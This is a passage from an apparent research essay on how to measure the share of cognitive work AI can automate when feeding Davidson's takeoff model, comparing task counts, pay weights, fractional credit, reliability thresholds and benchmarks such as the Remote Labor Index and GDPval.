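"Earnings per task" means the total amount all workers earn from doing a task. In year 2 of the ten-task example, the tasks AI can do each account for 4 percent of total pay on average, compared with an average of 10 percent across all ten tasks. The conversion factor is therefore 0.4, and multiplying the count share of 20 percent by it gives a pay-weighted share of 8 percent.

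| Year | Count share | Pay-weighted share | Pay-weighted share, pay order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 8% | 34% |
| 3 | 30% | 15% | 47% |
| 4 | 40% | 23% | 58% |
| 5 | 50% | 32% | 68% |
| 6 | 60% | 42% | 77% |
| 7 | 70% | 53% | 85% |
| 8 | 80% | 66% | 92% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% | 97% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Weighting tasks by pay moves the date when the automated share reaches 20 percent from year 2 to year 4. Full automation comes in year 10 in every case, so takeoff shortens from eight years to six, and the effective FLOP gap shrinks from 4 OOMs to 3. If AI instead automates the best-paid tasks first, as in the last column, the share reaches 20 percent in year 1 and takeoff lasts nine years. Weighting by pay can therefore shorten or lengthen takeoff, depending on whether the tasks AI learns last account for more of total wages than the tasks it learns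 first.

If the pay-weighted share drives progress under the previous section's feedback rule, AI can do task 4 in year 3.7. Takeoff then lasts 3.0 years by pay, 37 percent less than the 4.8 years by count. At constant speed, the reduction is 25 percent.

A count also depends on how finely an analyst divides the list. Suppose the analyst replaces task 10 with four smaller tasks, each with the same threshold and 5 percent of pay. The list now has 13 tasks, of which AI can do 15 percent in year 2 and 23 percent in year 3. The count therefore reaches 20 percent a year later, although nothing in the economy has changed. The pay-weighted share doesn't change, because the four smaller tasks still add up to 20 percent of pay.

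### From a list of tasks to a curve

To build a pay-weighted curve from real data, a modeller has to do the following:

1. List the tasks. The usual source is O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which divides 1,016 occupations into 18,796 tasks. These are much coarser than the lowest-level subtasks in Davidson's definition.
2. Split each occupation's pay across its tasks according to the time workers spend on them.
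3. Sort the tasks by the effective compute AI needs to do them.
4. Add up the pay weights in that order, and note the compute at which the total passes 20 percent.

The formula for the second step is:

pay for task k = sum over occupations of (workers × average yearly pay × fraction of working time spent on k)

Dividing this sum by the same sum for all cognitive tasks gives the pay weight. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) uses nearly the same formula to estimate how much Americans earn from programming, but adds a factor for the share of each task that is programming.

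Suppose workers in the ten-task economy earn $100 billion in total. Bookkeepers earn $20 billion and spend a quarter of their time on task 4, so $5 billion of their wages counts toward task 4. Managers earn $30 billion and spend a tenth of their time on it, which adds $3 billion. Nobody else does task 4, so its weight is 8 percent.

This method gives every hour in an occupation the same wage, so a surgeon's hour of paperwork counts as much as an hour of surgery. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) split pay the same way in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* and warn that the result is a proportional allocation of labour costs, not a measure of what any single task would earn on its own.

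The third step is the hardest because O*NET doesn't list the compute each task requires. A modeller has to use a rough order instead, such as tasks a chatbot can help with now, then tasks that need more software, then the rest.

### Whether the tasks AI finds harder pay more

Earnings per task equal hours per task times pay per hour, so the conversion factor has two parts. Research from 2026 suggests that one part often raises the factor while the other lowers it.

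*Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates how workers in nearly every US occupation divide their day, and compares the share of tasks exposed to language models with the share of working time those tasks take up. A task is "exposed" if a model could save a worker a good deal of time on it, even if the model couldn't do the whole task. For massage therapists, 44 percent of tasks are exposed, but those tasks, such as keeping treatment records and referring clients elsewhere, take up only 16 percent of working time. For forest and conservation workers, 29 percent of tasks are exposed, and they take up about 4 percent of working time. For actuaries, the share of time is larger than the share of tasks, at 89 percent compared with 37 percent, because they spend most of the day on a few exposed tasks such as calculating premiums.

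Weighting tasks by time instead of counting them lowers exposure in most occupations and raises it in the most exposed ones. These time shares are also pay shares within each occupation, because the conversion gives every hour in an occupation the same wage. The task count used for comparison gives half weight to tasks that O*NET labels supplemental.

Bouquet and Sheffi provide the best comparison of pay per hour. They divided the labour and earnings of about 84 million full-time-equivalent US workers in 2024 among 8,491 tasks, then grouped the tasks by whether a language model could halve the time they take.

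| Could a language model halve the time? | Share of labour | Share of pay | Pay relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, as a plain chatbot | 15.0% | 15.1% | 1.01 |
| Yes, with software built around it | 42.0% | 51.2% | 1.22 |
| No | 42.9% | 33.6% | 0.78 |

In this table, pay is average for the easiest group of tasks, high for the middle group and low for the hardest. If AI becomes able to do the tasks in order of difficulty, and pay is even within each group, the pay-weighted share reaches 20 percent when AI can do 19 percent of labour, and 50 percent when it can do 44 percent. Weighting hours by pay would therefore barely change when takeoff starts, but it would make the middle come earlier.

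The exposure labels come from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues and reflect what people expected of GPT-4, so the order may be out of date. Manual work also makes up nearly two thirds of the labour in the "no" group, so the group's low pay partly reflects the low pay of physical jobs. Among purely cognitive tasks, the hardest ones might pay quite well.

Unlike the two studies above, the Remote Labor Index (RLI) gives both a plain count and a pay-weighted share. It tests whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which used 240 projects, including video editing, architecture and data analysis, and recorded what each had cost. The paper reports the percentage of projects each agent completed and the total value of those projects, out of a possible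 $143,991.

| Agent | Share of projects | Value of completed projects | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | $520 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | $210 | 0.1% |

Every agent's share of the value is smaller than its share of the projects. For Manus the conversion factor is 0.48, close to the 0.4 in year 2 of the ten-task example. But Manus completed only six of the 240 projects (2.5 percent). Those six were worth $287 each on average, more than the median project ($200) but less than the mean (about $600). A few very expensive projects pull the mean up, and an agent that completed six projects at random would probably miss them too. At least one project cost more than $10,000, about 7 percent of the total value, so completing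 it would have put Manus's share of value well above its share of projects.

By 2026 the agents were completing enough projects for a better test. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 15.8 percent of projects, or about 38. The update gives no dollar values, but it reports that success rates no longer depend much on how long a project takes a person, and if anything rise slightly with length. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) notes that completion times in the RLI correlate well with what the freelancers earned. Together, these findings suggest that the conversion factor has moved closer to 1, but confirming this would require project-level prices.

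The evidence does not settle whether wage weighting raises or lowers the automated share for the economy as a whole. At the 20 percent mark, a modeller without better data could try conversion factors from about 0.5, as in the early RLI results, to about 1, as in Bouquet and Sheffi's comparison of labour and pay. In the middle of takeoff, the factor may well exceed 1.

### Choices inside a wage weight

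Two people who both weight tasks by wages can still get different curves. The biggest source of disagreement is probably how they divide working time among tasks, because O*NET records how often workers do a task but not how long it takes.

Bouquet and Sheffi assume that every occurrence of every task takes equally long. When they assumed that non-routine tasks take twice as long, the original shares accounted for 86 percent of the variation in the new ones. At five times as long, the figure fell to 56 percent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimated the durations. They had a language model judge which task takes longer in every pair within an occupation, then solved for durations that fit those rankings and a seven-hour day. Workers from five occupations ranked their own tasks, and the estimates agreed with the group's ranking about as well as a typical worker did. For 64 percent of occupations,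 though, no set of durations fit all the model's rankings, so the researchers had to drop some of them.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found a statistically significant correlation between ranking tasks by frequency and ranking them by total time in only 131 of 876 occupations, and the average correlation in those was negative. This casts doubt on Bouquet and Sheffi's weights for individual tasks. It matters less for their comparison of labour with pay, because they divide both among tasks in the same way.

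Other studies use rougher substitutes. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) divides time according to O*NET's importance scores. But barbers rate both sterilising instruments and cutting hair as highly important, and they surely spend more of the day cutting hair. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) uses the order of duties in job adverts, giving each duty 75 percent of the weight of the one before. For one civil service post, this gives an AI exposure score of 0.444, compared with 0.433 under equal weights and 0.493 if the weight halves at each step.

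The FTM's formula adds up dollars, so an occupation's weight should be its number of workers times their mean pay. Using median pay understates the weight of occupations in which a few people earn a great deal. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the value AI produces per unit of energy, reports a higher value with mean wages than with median ones. It also warns against counting wages twice. A task that takes an hour at $100 has five times the value of one that takes an hour at $20. Multiplying those values by hourly wages again raises the ratio to 25.

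Davidson's formula uses hourly salary, which suggests pay without benefits. Including benefits doesn't change the weights if they add the same percentage to everyone's pay. If they add the same dollar amount for each worker, as a flat insurance premium would, they raise the weights of low-paid tasks.

The FTM simulates the world economy, but O*NET and its accompanying wage surveys describe the United States. *The Iceberg Index* (2025), a study of how far AI's skills overlap with those of American workers, values the US labour market at $9.4 trillion. Davidson roughly estimates worldwide labour income at $50 trillion, so US data cover less than a fifth of the pay in his model. Global wage data would probably give more weight to farming and less to office work. A modeller who uses American weights should say so, because readers can't tell from the resulting percentage.

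**Base year.** The FTM's weights refer to 2020, whereas Bouquet and Sheffi use earnings from 2024. They convert those earnings to 1999 dollars, which doesn't change the shares because the same price index applies to everyone. The RLI, however, mixes prices from different years. Its prices date from when each freelancer finished the work, mostly within the previous five years, and Mazeika and colleagues did not adjust them for inflation, so older projects get slightly too little weight.

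**The cognitive part of a physical job.** The FTM counts a plumber's thinking but not the physical work, and no wage survey separates the two. *Working with AI* (2025) offers one workable method. It used GPT-5 to label every O*NET task by whether the task requires touching or moving people or objects, then built a separate set of weights for tasks that don't. Those weights would leave too much out of the FTM, because they drop the plumber's thinking along with the physical work.

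Whether manual tasks are counted matters when the share is near 20 percent. In Bouquet and Sheffi's data, tasks that a plain chatbot could speed up make up 15 percent of all labour. Removing manual tasks from both the numerator and the denominator raises the figure to about 20 percent.

This boundary can also change the date of full automation, which other weight changes do not affect. If a modeller classifies task 10 in the example as wholly physical, its weight falls to zero and the other nine weights must be rescaled. The 20 percent date stays in year 4, but full automation comes in year 9, so takeoff lasts five years.

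### Why 2020 weights drift away from actual spending

The FTM keeps its 2020 weights for the whole simulation, but spending on each task will change, partly because of AI.

By year 4 of the example, AI can do four of the ten tasks, which accounted for 23 percent of pay in the base year. Suppose firms use AI for all four, pay a tenth of the old cost and buy the same amount. For every $100 they used to spend on all ten tasks, they now spend $2.30 on the automated four and $77 on the rest, so the automated tasks make up about 3 percent of spending. The automation share for the same AI systems is therefore 23 percent with base-year weights and about 3 percent with year-4 weights.

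Demand can offset this. If firms buy ten times as much of each automated task when its price falls by 90%, spending on it stays the same. But if the analyst weights tasks only by the wages people still earn from them, automated tasks get zero weight however much of them firms buy, because nobody is paid to do them. The measured share of tasks automated can then stay low even as AI takes over more tasks.

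Mazeika and colleagues avoid the problem by tracking the cost of a fixed set of projects, as a consumer price index tracks a fixed basket of goods. Their measure, "autoflation", is the percentage by which this cost falls when a client uses the cheapest method that works for each project, human or AI. In the example, with AI at a tenth of the human cost, autoflation would be nine tenths of 23 percent, or 20.7 percent. If AI cost nothing, it would equal the pay-weighted share.

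New tasks cause a second kind of drift. Bouquet and Sheffi point out that O*NET is slow to add tasks, so it may understate emerging kinds of work. AI may create some of that work. Brand and Burnham expect people to spend more time planning, delegating and checking results as AI takes over the execution of tasks.

Suppose that by year 10 people earn money from tasks that weren't on the 2020 list, and that these earnings equal a quarter of what the whole list originally paid. If AI can do every task on the old list but none of the new ones, its share of the longer list is 100/125, or 80 percent. Mazeika and colleagues give a reason to think this gap would not last. People replaced by calculators could retrain for jobs that calculators couldn't do, but an AI able to automate all of today's remote work would probably have skills general enough to learn new jobs as they arise.

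Keeping the 2020 weights throughout an FTM run is safest, because Davidson estimated the 20 percent threshold with them in mind. If a user updates the weights during the run, the share can fall even though AI has lost no abilities, and the 20 percent threshold no longer refers to the same work. A modeller who also cares about current spending can report it separately.

### How to spot an unlabelled count

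A task count is easy to miss when every task in a study also has a price. In OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, experts compare AI's work on realistic office tasks with that of professionals. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, in their paper *GDPval*, chose 44 occupations partly for their high total wages, and priced each task by multiplying the time it takes by the occupation's median hourly wage. But their headline result, that Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the professional 47.6 percent of the time, does not use those prices. Each occupation supplies five of the 220 graded tasks, regardless of its total wages. A forecaster who enters 47.6 percent into the FTM as a pay-weighted share is therefore treating a share of task counts as a share of pay, and is also assuming that the benchmark represents all cognitive work.

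MIT's *The Iceberg Index* labels its unit properly, explaining that a score of 12 percent means skills representing 12 percent of an occupation's wage value, not 12 percent of jobs.

Where a forecast has no such label, it may be possible to tell from the numbers whether the share is of tasks or of value. For example, a forecast might extend the published scores of Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* to the month in which AI can do 20 percent of remote freelance work. The lower scores on the RLI leaderboard include 2.50, 2.08, 1.67, 1.25 and 0.83 percent, which are 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 projects out of 240. Shares of value would not fall into equal steps like that, because the projects cost different amounts. Another clue is that Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have the same score, although Sonnet's completed projects were worth about 50 percent more.

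Another way to check any forecast with a published formula is to double the pay for one group of tasks and recalculate the share automated. If the share doesn't change, the forecast uses a count or some other weight that ignores pay.

Mistaking a task count for a pay-weighted share causes a larger error in dates when the share is rising slowly. The best RLI score rose from 2.5 to 15.8 percent in roughly eight months, doubling about every three months. At that pace, the count would pass 20 percent a month later. With the 2025 conversion factor of 0.48, the 15.8 percent count becomes a pay-weighted share of only 7.6 percent, which would take about four months to reach 20 percent. The mistake would therefore bring the date forward by three months. Neither date is a serious prediction, because part of the rise came from better software around the models. In the ten-task example, where the share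 grows far more slowly, the same mistake brings the 20 percent date forward by two years.

An outsider cannot correct the latest RLI scores in this way. Scale Labs lists "dollars earned" among its main metrics, but its leaderboard shows only the percentage of projects completed. To convert that percentage to dollars, a forecaster would need to know which projects each agent completed and what each project cost.

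## Switching from whole tasks to fractions of tasks

In the ten-task example so far, AI can do either all of a task or none of it. In practice, AI may be able to draft a report years before it can also find the data and defend the conclusions in a meeting. Under whole-task credit, a task counts as automated only when AI can do all of it. Under fractional credit, it counts in proportion to the part that AI can do:

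whole-task share = sum of the weights of the tasks that AI can do completely

fractional share = sum over all tasks of (weight × fraction of the task that AI can do)

Working time is the natural measure of the fraction. If AI can do the parts of a task that take 30 percent of the time people spend on it, the task adds 30 percent of its weight to the share automated.

Suppose AI can do half of each task in the example two years before it can do the whole task. Compute grows by half an OOM a year, so half a task needs a tenth as much compute as the whole task. In year 1, AI can do all of task 1 and half of tasks 2 and 3, so the share by count is 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 percent.

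| Year | Whole-task, by count | Fractional, by count | Whole-task, by pay | Fractional, by pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 4% |
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 3% | 9% |
| 2 | 20% | 30% | 8% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 30% | 40% | 15% | 23.5% |
| 4 | 40% | 50% | 23% | 32.5% |
| 6 | 60% | 70% | 42% | 54% |
| 8 | 80% | 90% | 66% | 83% |
| 9 | 90% | 95% | 80% | 90% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When all tasks count equally, switching to fractional credit moves the 20 percent date from year 2 to year 1 and lengthens takeoff from eight years to nine. When tasks are weighted by pay, the switch moves the date from year 4 to year 3 and lengthens takeoff from six years to seven. In any economy, fractional credit can only lengthen takeoff or leave it unchanged, because the fractional share is never lower than the whole-task share and both reach 100 percent on the same date.

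Fractional credit amounts to splitting each task into subtasks. If we split every task in the example into two halves, each worth 5 percent, and set the first half's threshold one OOM below the second's, whole-task credit for the 20 halves produces exactly the fractional column above. The FTM's tasks are already lowest-level subtasks, so it gives fractional credit for anything larger. According to *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, the average O*NET task contains just under four subtasks. The share of O*NET tasks that AI can do from start to finish is therefore probably too low to use as an input to the FTM.

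Once automation feeds back into research, the modeller also has to decide whether a half-automated task reduces the work left to people. Under the earlier feedback rule, if only fully automated tasks reduce that work, AI becomes able to do every task in year 5.5, and takeoff measured with fractional credit lasts 4.5 years. If half-automated tasks reduce it too, AI reaches that point in year 4.6 and takeoff lasts 3.7 years. Fractional credit changes only how takeoff is measured in the first case, while the second result depends on the empirical claim that firms can use an AI that does half a task.

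### Davidson's argument for a narrow gap

Davidson doubts that automating part of a task always saves work. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example of an AI that can write a presentation, but only from a plan in a suitable format. Preparing that plan may take as much work as the AI saves. He therefore suspects that AI will partly automate few tasks until it is close to doing whole high-level tasks. It may reach that point for most high-level tasks at about the same time, because they draw on similar abilities, and the effective FLOP gap would then be narrow.

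Davidson's toy case has 100 low-level tasks, which AI learns one by one in random order. Each high-level task needs 90 of them, and partial automation becomes practical only once AI can do 80 of the 90. Davidson gives no numbers for the result, but they are easy to calculate if the 90 are chosen at random for each high-level task.

When AI can do 88 low-level tasks, it can't do the other 12. A high-level task can tolerate 10 gaps, so it passes the test if at least 2 of those 12 are among the 10 low-level tasks that it doesn't need. With m low-level tasks still missing, the probability that exactly j of them are among the unneeded 10 is

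C(m, j) × C(100 − m, 10 − j) ÷ C(100, 10)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For m = 12 this gives 0.26 for j = 0 and 0.40 for j = 1, which leaves 0.34 for 2 or more.

| Low-level tasks AI can do | High-level tasks that pass the 80-of-90 test |
|---|---|
| 86 | 3% |
| 87 | 12% |
| 88 | 34% |
| 89 | 71% |
| 90 | 100% |

The share of high-level tasks that pass reaches a fifth only when AI can do about 88 of the 100 low-level tasks. This is still true if each passing task counts only for the part AI can do, because the share then rises from 11 percent at 87 low-level tasks to 31 percent at 88.

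To convert this into years, suppose AI can do 20 low-level tasks at 1e32 FLOP and all 100 at 1e36, with the thresholds spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each additional task then requires another 4/80, or 0.05, OOMs of compute. The 88th task comes 68 steps after the 20th, which adds 3.4 OOMs and puts it at 10^35.4 FLOP. Measuring from the 88th task instead of the 20th reduces the gap to all 100 tasks from 4 OOMs to 0.6. If compute grows by half an OOM a year, takeoff lasts about 1.2 years instead of eight.

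The result depends heavily on when partial automation becomes practical, and even more on how much high-level tasks overlap. If partial automation becomes practical at 45 of the 90 low-level tasks instead of 80, a fifth of high-level tasks pass when AI can do 49 low-level tasks, and takeoff lasts about five years. Suppose instead that there are ten high-level tasks, each made up of ten low-level tasks of similar difficulty that no other high-level task uses, and partial automation needs nine of the ten. The second high-level task then passes when AI can do 19 low-level tasks, and the 20 percent date hardly moves. Awkward handovers therefore narrow the gap only if most jobs contain some of the work that is hardest for AI.

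This toy case does not justify entering a gap of 0.6 OOMs in the FTM. Davidson's estimate of 4 OOMs already includes a reduction for awkward handovers, so applying the toy case to it would count the same obstacle twice. With feedback, such a narrow gap would also delay full automation, which this calculation misses because it assumes constant growth.

### Evidence on partial automation

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, offer a more detailed account of why partial automation can be awkward. They model a job as a sequence of steps. A worker has to check what AI produces, but if AI does several steps in a row, the worker checks only the last one. If any step fails, the AI has to try the whole chain again:

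expected time for a chain = time for one attempt and check ÷ probability that every step succeeds

Suppose a person takes 60 minutes per step, one AI attempt and check takes 30 minutes whether it covers one step or three, and AI succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time. Three adjacent AI steps then take 30 ÷ 0.9³, or 41 minutes in total, on average. If steps that only people can do separate them, each AI step takes 30 ÷ 0.9, or 33 minutes, for a total of 100. A person would need 180 minutes for the three steps, so AI saves 139 minutes when they are adjacent but only 80 when they are separated, even though it does the same steps in both cases.

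The researchers tested this by comparing the steps AI could help with to the steps for which people use the chatbot Claude. In 525 groups of business processes, AI did a smaller share of the steps when those it could help with were more scattered. An increase of one standard deviation in scatter was associated with a fall of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in the share of steps done with AI. Across 872 occupations, the effect was close to zero and not statistically significant, but this test was weaker because a language model had supplied the order of the steps, whereas practitioners had recorded it for the business processes. In a separate test on occupations, AI was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do a step if it also did the step just before or after it.

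These results are correlations, and the labels for business processes came from a loose match with O*NET tasks. The results give moderate support to the claim that AI's usefulness depends on which steps it can do as well as how many. The model also predicts that better AI may change little in a workflow until longer chains become worthwhile, after which several steps switch to AI together. Within one workflow, this resembles Davidson's toy case. But different workflows can switch at different times, so the economy-wide share could still rise smoothly.

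The other half of Davidson's argument is that AI becomes able to do most high-level tasks at about the same time. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It uses more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers of how well 41 language models did realistic, mostly text-based tasks. Success rates were only 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks that take a person ten times as long, and they rose by 7.9 to 10 points a year. At that pace, AI reaches a given success rate on ten-hour tasks only eight to ten months after reaching it on one-hour tasks. Success rates differed more between fields, from 49.8 percent in legal work to 69 percent in installation, maintenance and repair, a gap equal to roughly two years of progress.

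This suggests that a large block of office work could become automatable within a few years. It is weaker evidence about the full gap from 20 to 100 percent, because the researchers kept only tasks for which GPT-4 predicted that a language model would cut the time needed by at least 10 percent. The tasks that are hardest for AI are probably missing.

The main objection to the narrow gap is that firms can rebuild workflows around what AI does well. Davidson acknowledges in a footnote that AI may let people restructure a high-level task so that it needs different subtasks. For example, if firms stop asking for slides, AI's inability to plan them no longer matters. Demirer and colleagues similarly distinguish a short run, in which job boundaries are fixed, from a long run, in which firms redraw them. They tested only the short run because too little time has passed for reorganisation to show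 up in the data. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Kim and colleagues, who gave startups the same tools and training and varied only what founders learned about reorganising production around AI.

It can also be worthwhile to leave a task partly automated permanently. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* models firms that choose how accurate an AI system to pay for. Each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so the cheapest option is often to automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. The paper applies this model to 420 tasks that involve computer vision and finds that individual firms could profitably automate work that accounts for about 11 percent of the pay for those tasks, mostly through partial automation. Counting only fully automated tasks would leave out most of that work. When all firms doing a task share one AI system, automating most of the task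 becomes worthwhile, though a small part usually stays with people. These results come from a cost model rather than observations of firms, and they cover only computer vision.

Some savings need hardly any reorganisation. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time and money an expert would save by asking a model for the finished work, checking it, and doing the task themselves if the result wasn't good enough. On their benchmark, an average task takes an expert seven hours, and graders took over an hour to compare two pieces of work. If checking takes one hour and 47.6 percent of attempts are good enough, the expected time is 1 + 0.524 × 7, or about 4.7 hours, a saving of one third. However, the benchmark gives the model a complete description of each task, and performance dropped when the researchers supplied less context. In ordinary work somebody has to write that description, which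 is the same obstacle as Davidson's suitably formatted plan.

The evidence suggests that awkward handovers delay partial automation without preventing it, so how much they narrow the gap depends on how long takeoff lasts. In a two-year takeoff, firms have little time to rebuild their workflows and the first useful automation comes close to the end, whereas over twenty years they have time to adapt to weaker systems. Davidson considered this and kept his downward adjustment, because even a large gap took under 20 years to cross in his framework. The gap in the FTM is a fixed input, so the model doesn't widen it when takeoff is long. A user who enters a small gap because workflows change slowly should therefore check that the resulting takeoff is short.

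*GATE* is even less flexible on this point. It represents how well human and AI labour combine with a single parameter that stays constant throughout the simulation, so it can't represent partial automation that starts out awkward and becomes easier as firms reorganise. *GATE* calls this treatment "quite simplified".

### Cut-offs that turn fractions into yes or no

Many studies use a third rule, which counts a task as fully automated, or "exposed" to AI, once AI passes some threshold short of doing the whole task. With a cut-off of one half, each task in the ten-task example counts two years before AI can do all of it. The share by count reaches 20 percent in year 0 and 100 percent in year 8. Takeoff still lasts eight years, but both dates come two years too early. In year 8, AI can do only half of tasks 9 and 10, so a reported share of 100 percent does not mean full automation. A modeller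 who uses such a cut-off for the starting point should still take the end point from whole tasks.

In Demirer and colleagues' data, 44 percent of O*NET tasks pass the halve-the-time test that Bouquet and Sheffi also used. The fractional share could then be anywhere from 22 percent to about 72 percent. It is 22 percent if AI saves exactly half the time on the tasks that pass and nothing on the rest, and about 72 percent if AI saves all the time on the tasks that pass and just under half on the rest. To narrow the range, a modeller needs the estimated saving for each task, which the yes-or-no label leaves out. Mertens and colleagues chose their tasks using a looser cut-off of 10 percent, so a task can pass when people still do nine tenths of the work.

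Cut-offs for whole occupations can change the modeled takeoff more drastically. Patwardhan and colleagues called an occupation digital if at least 60 percent of its tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency, were digital. They used this rule to choose occupations for their benchmark, but a forecaster could apply the same cut-off to the share of tasks automated.

Suppose the ten tasks belong to two occupations with five tasks each, and an occupation counts as automated once AI can do three of its five tasks. If the first occupation has tasks 1 to 5 and the second has tasks 6 to 10, the first is automated in year 3 and the second in year 8. The share automated jumps from zero to 50 percent and then to 100 percent, and takeoff lasts five years. If one occupation instead has the odd-numbered tasks and the other has the even-numbered ones, they are automated in years 5 and 6, and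 takeoff lasts one year. The tasks and the threshold are the same in both cases. As in Davidson's toy case, bundles with a similar mix of easy and hard tasks reach the threshold at almost the same time.

### Required success rates

AI often succeeds at a task on some attempts and fails on others, so a definition needs to state the success rate it requires. Davidson's "readily perform" doesn't specify one.

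It also needs a standard of quality. Mertens and colleagues asked workers to rate each result from 1 to 9. Scores of 4 to 6 meant the result was useful but needed editing, and 7 or more meant it could be used as it was. Averaged over all models and tasks, 60 percent of results were at least minimally sufficient, 49.7 percent were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27 percent were better. Davidson's email example requires AI's output to be as good as people's, so 49.7 percent is probably the closest match to the FTM. That figure covers only tasks that passed the 10 percent screen, so a modeller would have to multiply it by those tasks' share of all cognitive work. Giving fractional credit for results that needed editing would raise it.

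For minimally sufficient work, the study's fitted curve implies a success rate of about 73 percent on tasks that take a person one minute, 63 percent at one hour, 57 percent at ten hours and 50 percent at a hundred hours. If a modeller groups tasks by length and counts a group as automated when AI succeeds at least half the time, every group up to a hundred hours counts. If the required rate is 80 percent, no group counts, not even the one-minute tasks. These rates are averages, and AI surely exceeds 80 percent on many individual tasks. But when most success rates lie between 50 and 75 percent, a small change in the required rate can change whether a great deal of work counts as automated.

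Giving each task credit equal to its success rate avoids the sudden jump at the threshold and puts the automated share at 60 percent. This overstates the labour saved, because somebody has to check all the results to find the 40 percent that aren't good enough.

The trend in these data shows how far the requirement moves the date. The failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that continues, the wait between two required success rates is

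wait = halving time × log₂(failure rate allowed by the lower requirement ÷ failure rate allowed by the higher one)

Going from 50 to 80 percent reliability means cutting the failure rate from 50 to 20 percent, a factor of 2.5. That takes 1.32 halvings, or 2.9 to 3.7 years. The best models reached about 70 percent on 1.5-hour tasks in the third quarter of 2025. At that rate, they passed 50 percent between mid-2023 and the start of 2024 and would pass 80 percent between late 2026 and spring 2027. Going from 80 to 99 percent would take another 9 to 12 years. The trend is based on little more than a year of data, and Mertens and colleagues regard its continuation as a fast scenario.

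The wait is this long because success depends so little on task length. In these data, the length of task that models can complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. On the fitted curve, going from 50 to 80 percent success takes about 17 doublings, or 3.8 years, which is close to the estimate above. If the curve were five times as steep, it would take 3.4 doublings, or nine months. Tests by the research organisation METR, mostly on software and research tasks, do show success falling steeply with length. The choice between 50 and 80 percent may therefore shift a forecast by months for AI research and by years for general office work.

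Completing a whole task also requires more reliability than completing its parts. If a task has ten steps that succeed or fail independently, AI needs to succeed at each step 93.3 percent of the time to finish the whole task half the time, and 97.8 percent of the time to finish it four times out of five. An AI that succeeds at 90 percent of steps would finish only 35 percent of such tasks. In real office work, success seems to fall less as tasks get longer. If a task ten times as long had ten times as many independent steps, a success rate of 60 percent would fall to under 1 percent, a much larger drop than the 6.6 percentage points that Mertens and colleagues found.

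Requiring a higher success rate, unlike changing the weights, delays full automation as well as the 20 percent date. In the ten-task example, suppose the original thresholds are for 50 percent success and every task takes three more years to reach 80 percent. With every task counted equally, the 20 percent date moves to year 5 and full automation to year 13, so takeoff still lasts eight years. If task 2 takes one more year but task 10 takes five, and the order of the tasks doesn't change, the dates are years 3 and 15, and takeoff lasts twelve years.

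The waits will probably differ between tasks, since people tolerate a clumsy email far more readily than a car crash. A single required success rate will therefore be too strict for some tasks and too lenient for others. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* draws on a survey of 3,778 workers and experts who estimated how accurate AI would have to be at particular tasks. A modeller could use estimates like these to set a separate threshold for each task. Without them, the modeller can run the calculation at 50 and at 80 percent and report both dates.

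## Switching from what AI can do to what it is used for

So far, a task in the ten-task example has counted as automated as soon as AI could do it. Someone who wants to know when jobs will change may care more about when firms hand the work over. The deployed share includes only the tasks for which firms use AI in place of people, which makes it a stricter standard than "readily perform" or "readily automate".

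The FTM cannot estimate the deployed share because it assumes that firms start using AI for a task as soon as AI can readily automate it. A footnote in the *Takeoff speeds report* lists some of the factors this assumption leaves out: regulation, resistance from incumbents, and the effort of fitting AI into a workflow.

### Enough chips to run the copies

The FTM's runtime test checks whether the available chips can run enough copies of an AI to automate a task. The test has four inputs: how many people do the task, how much compute goes to running AI on that kind of work, how much compute one copy needs to match one person, and how much more productive an AI is for other reasons, such as not sleeping.

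For software research, the *Takeoff speeds report* starts with 1.6 million people in 2022 and divides their time evenly among the tasks AI has not yet taken over. It assumes that an AI able to do every task is about 60 times as productive as a human researcher, so about 27,000 copies could replace the whole field. According to the report, the true headcount is 10 to 100 times lower, so even fewer copies would be needed to pass the test.

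The supply of copies follows from the size of the training run. A cluster of chips that finishes a run in four months (about 1e7 seconds) can afterwards run the finished AI:

copies = training compute ÷ (seconds of training × FLOP per second for one copy)

If training took 1e32 FLOP and each copy needs 1e16 FLOP per second, the training cluster can run about a billion copies. If training took 1e36 FLOP, it can run ten trillion, which matches Davidson's figure. Larger training runs use more chips, which are then available to run copies, so the runtime test rarely matters when training requirements are high.

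| Training compute for full automation (FLOP) | Copies if each needs 1e16 FLOP per second | Copies if smaller training runs also mean smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| 1e36 | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 1e32 | 1 billion | 100 billion |
| 1e30 | 10 million | 10 billion |
| 1e28 | 100,000 | 1 billion |

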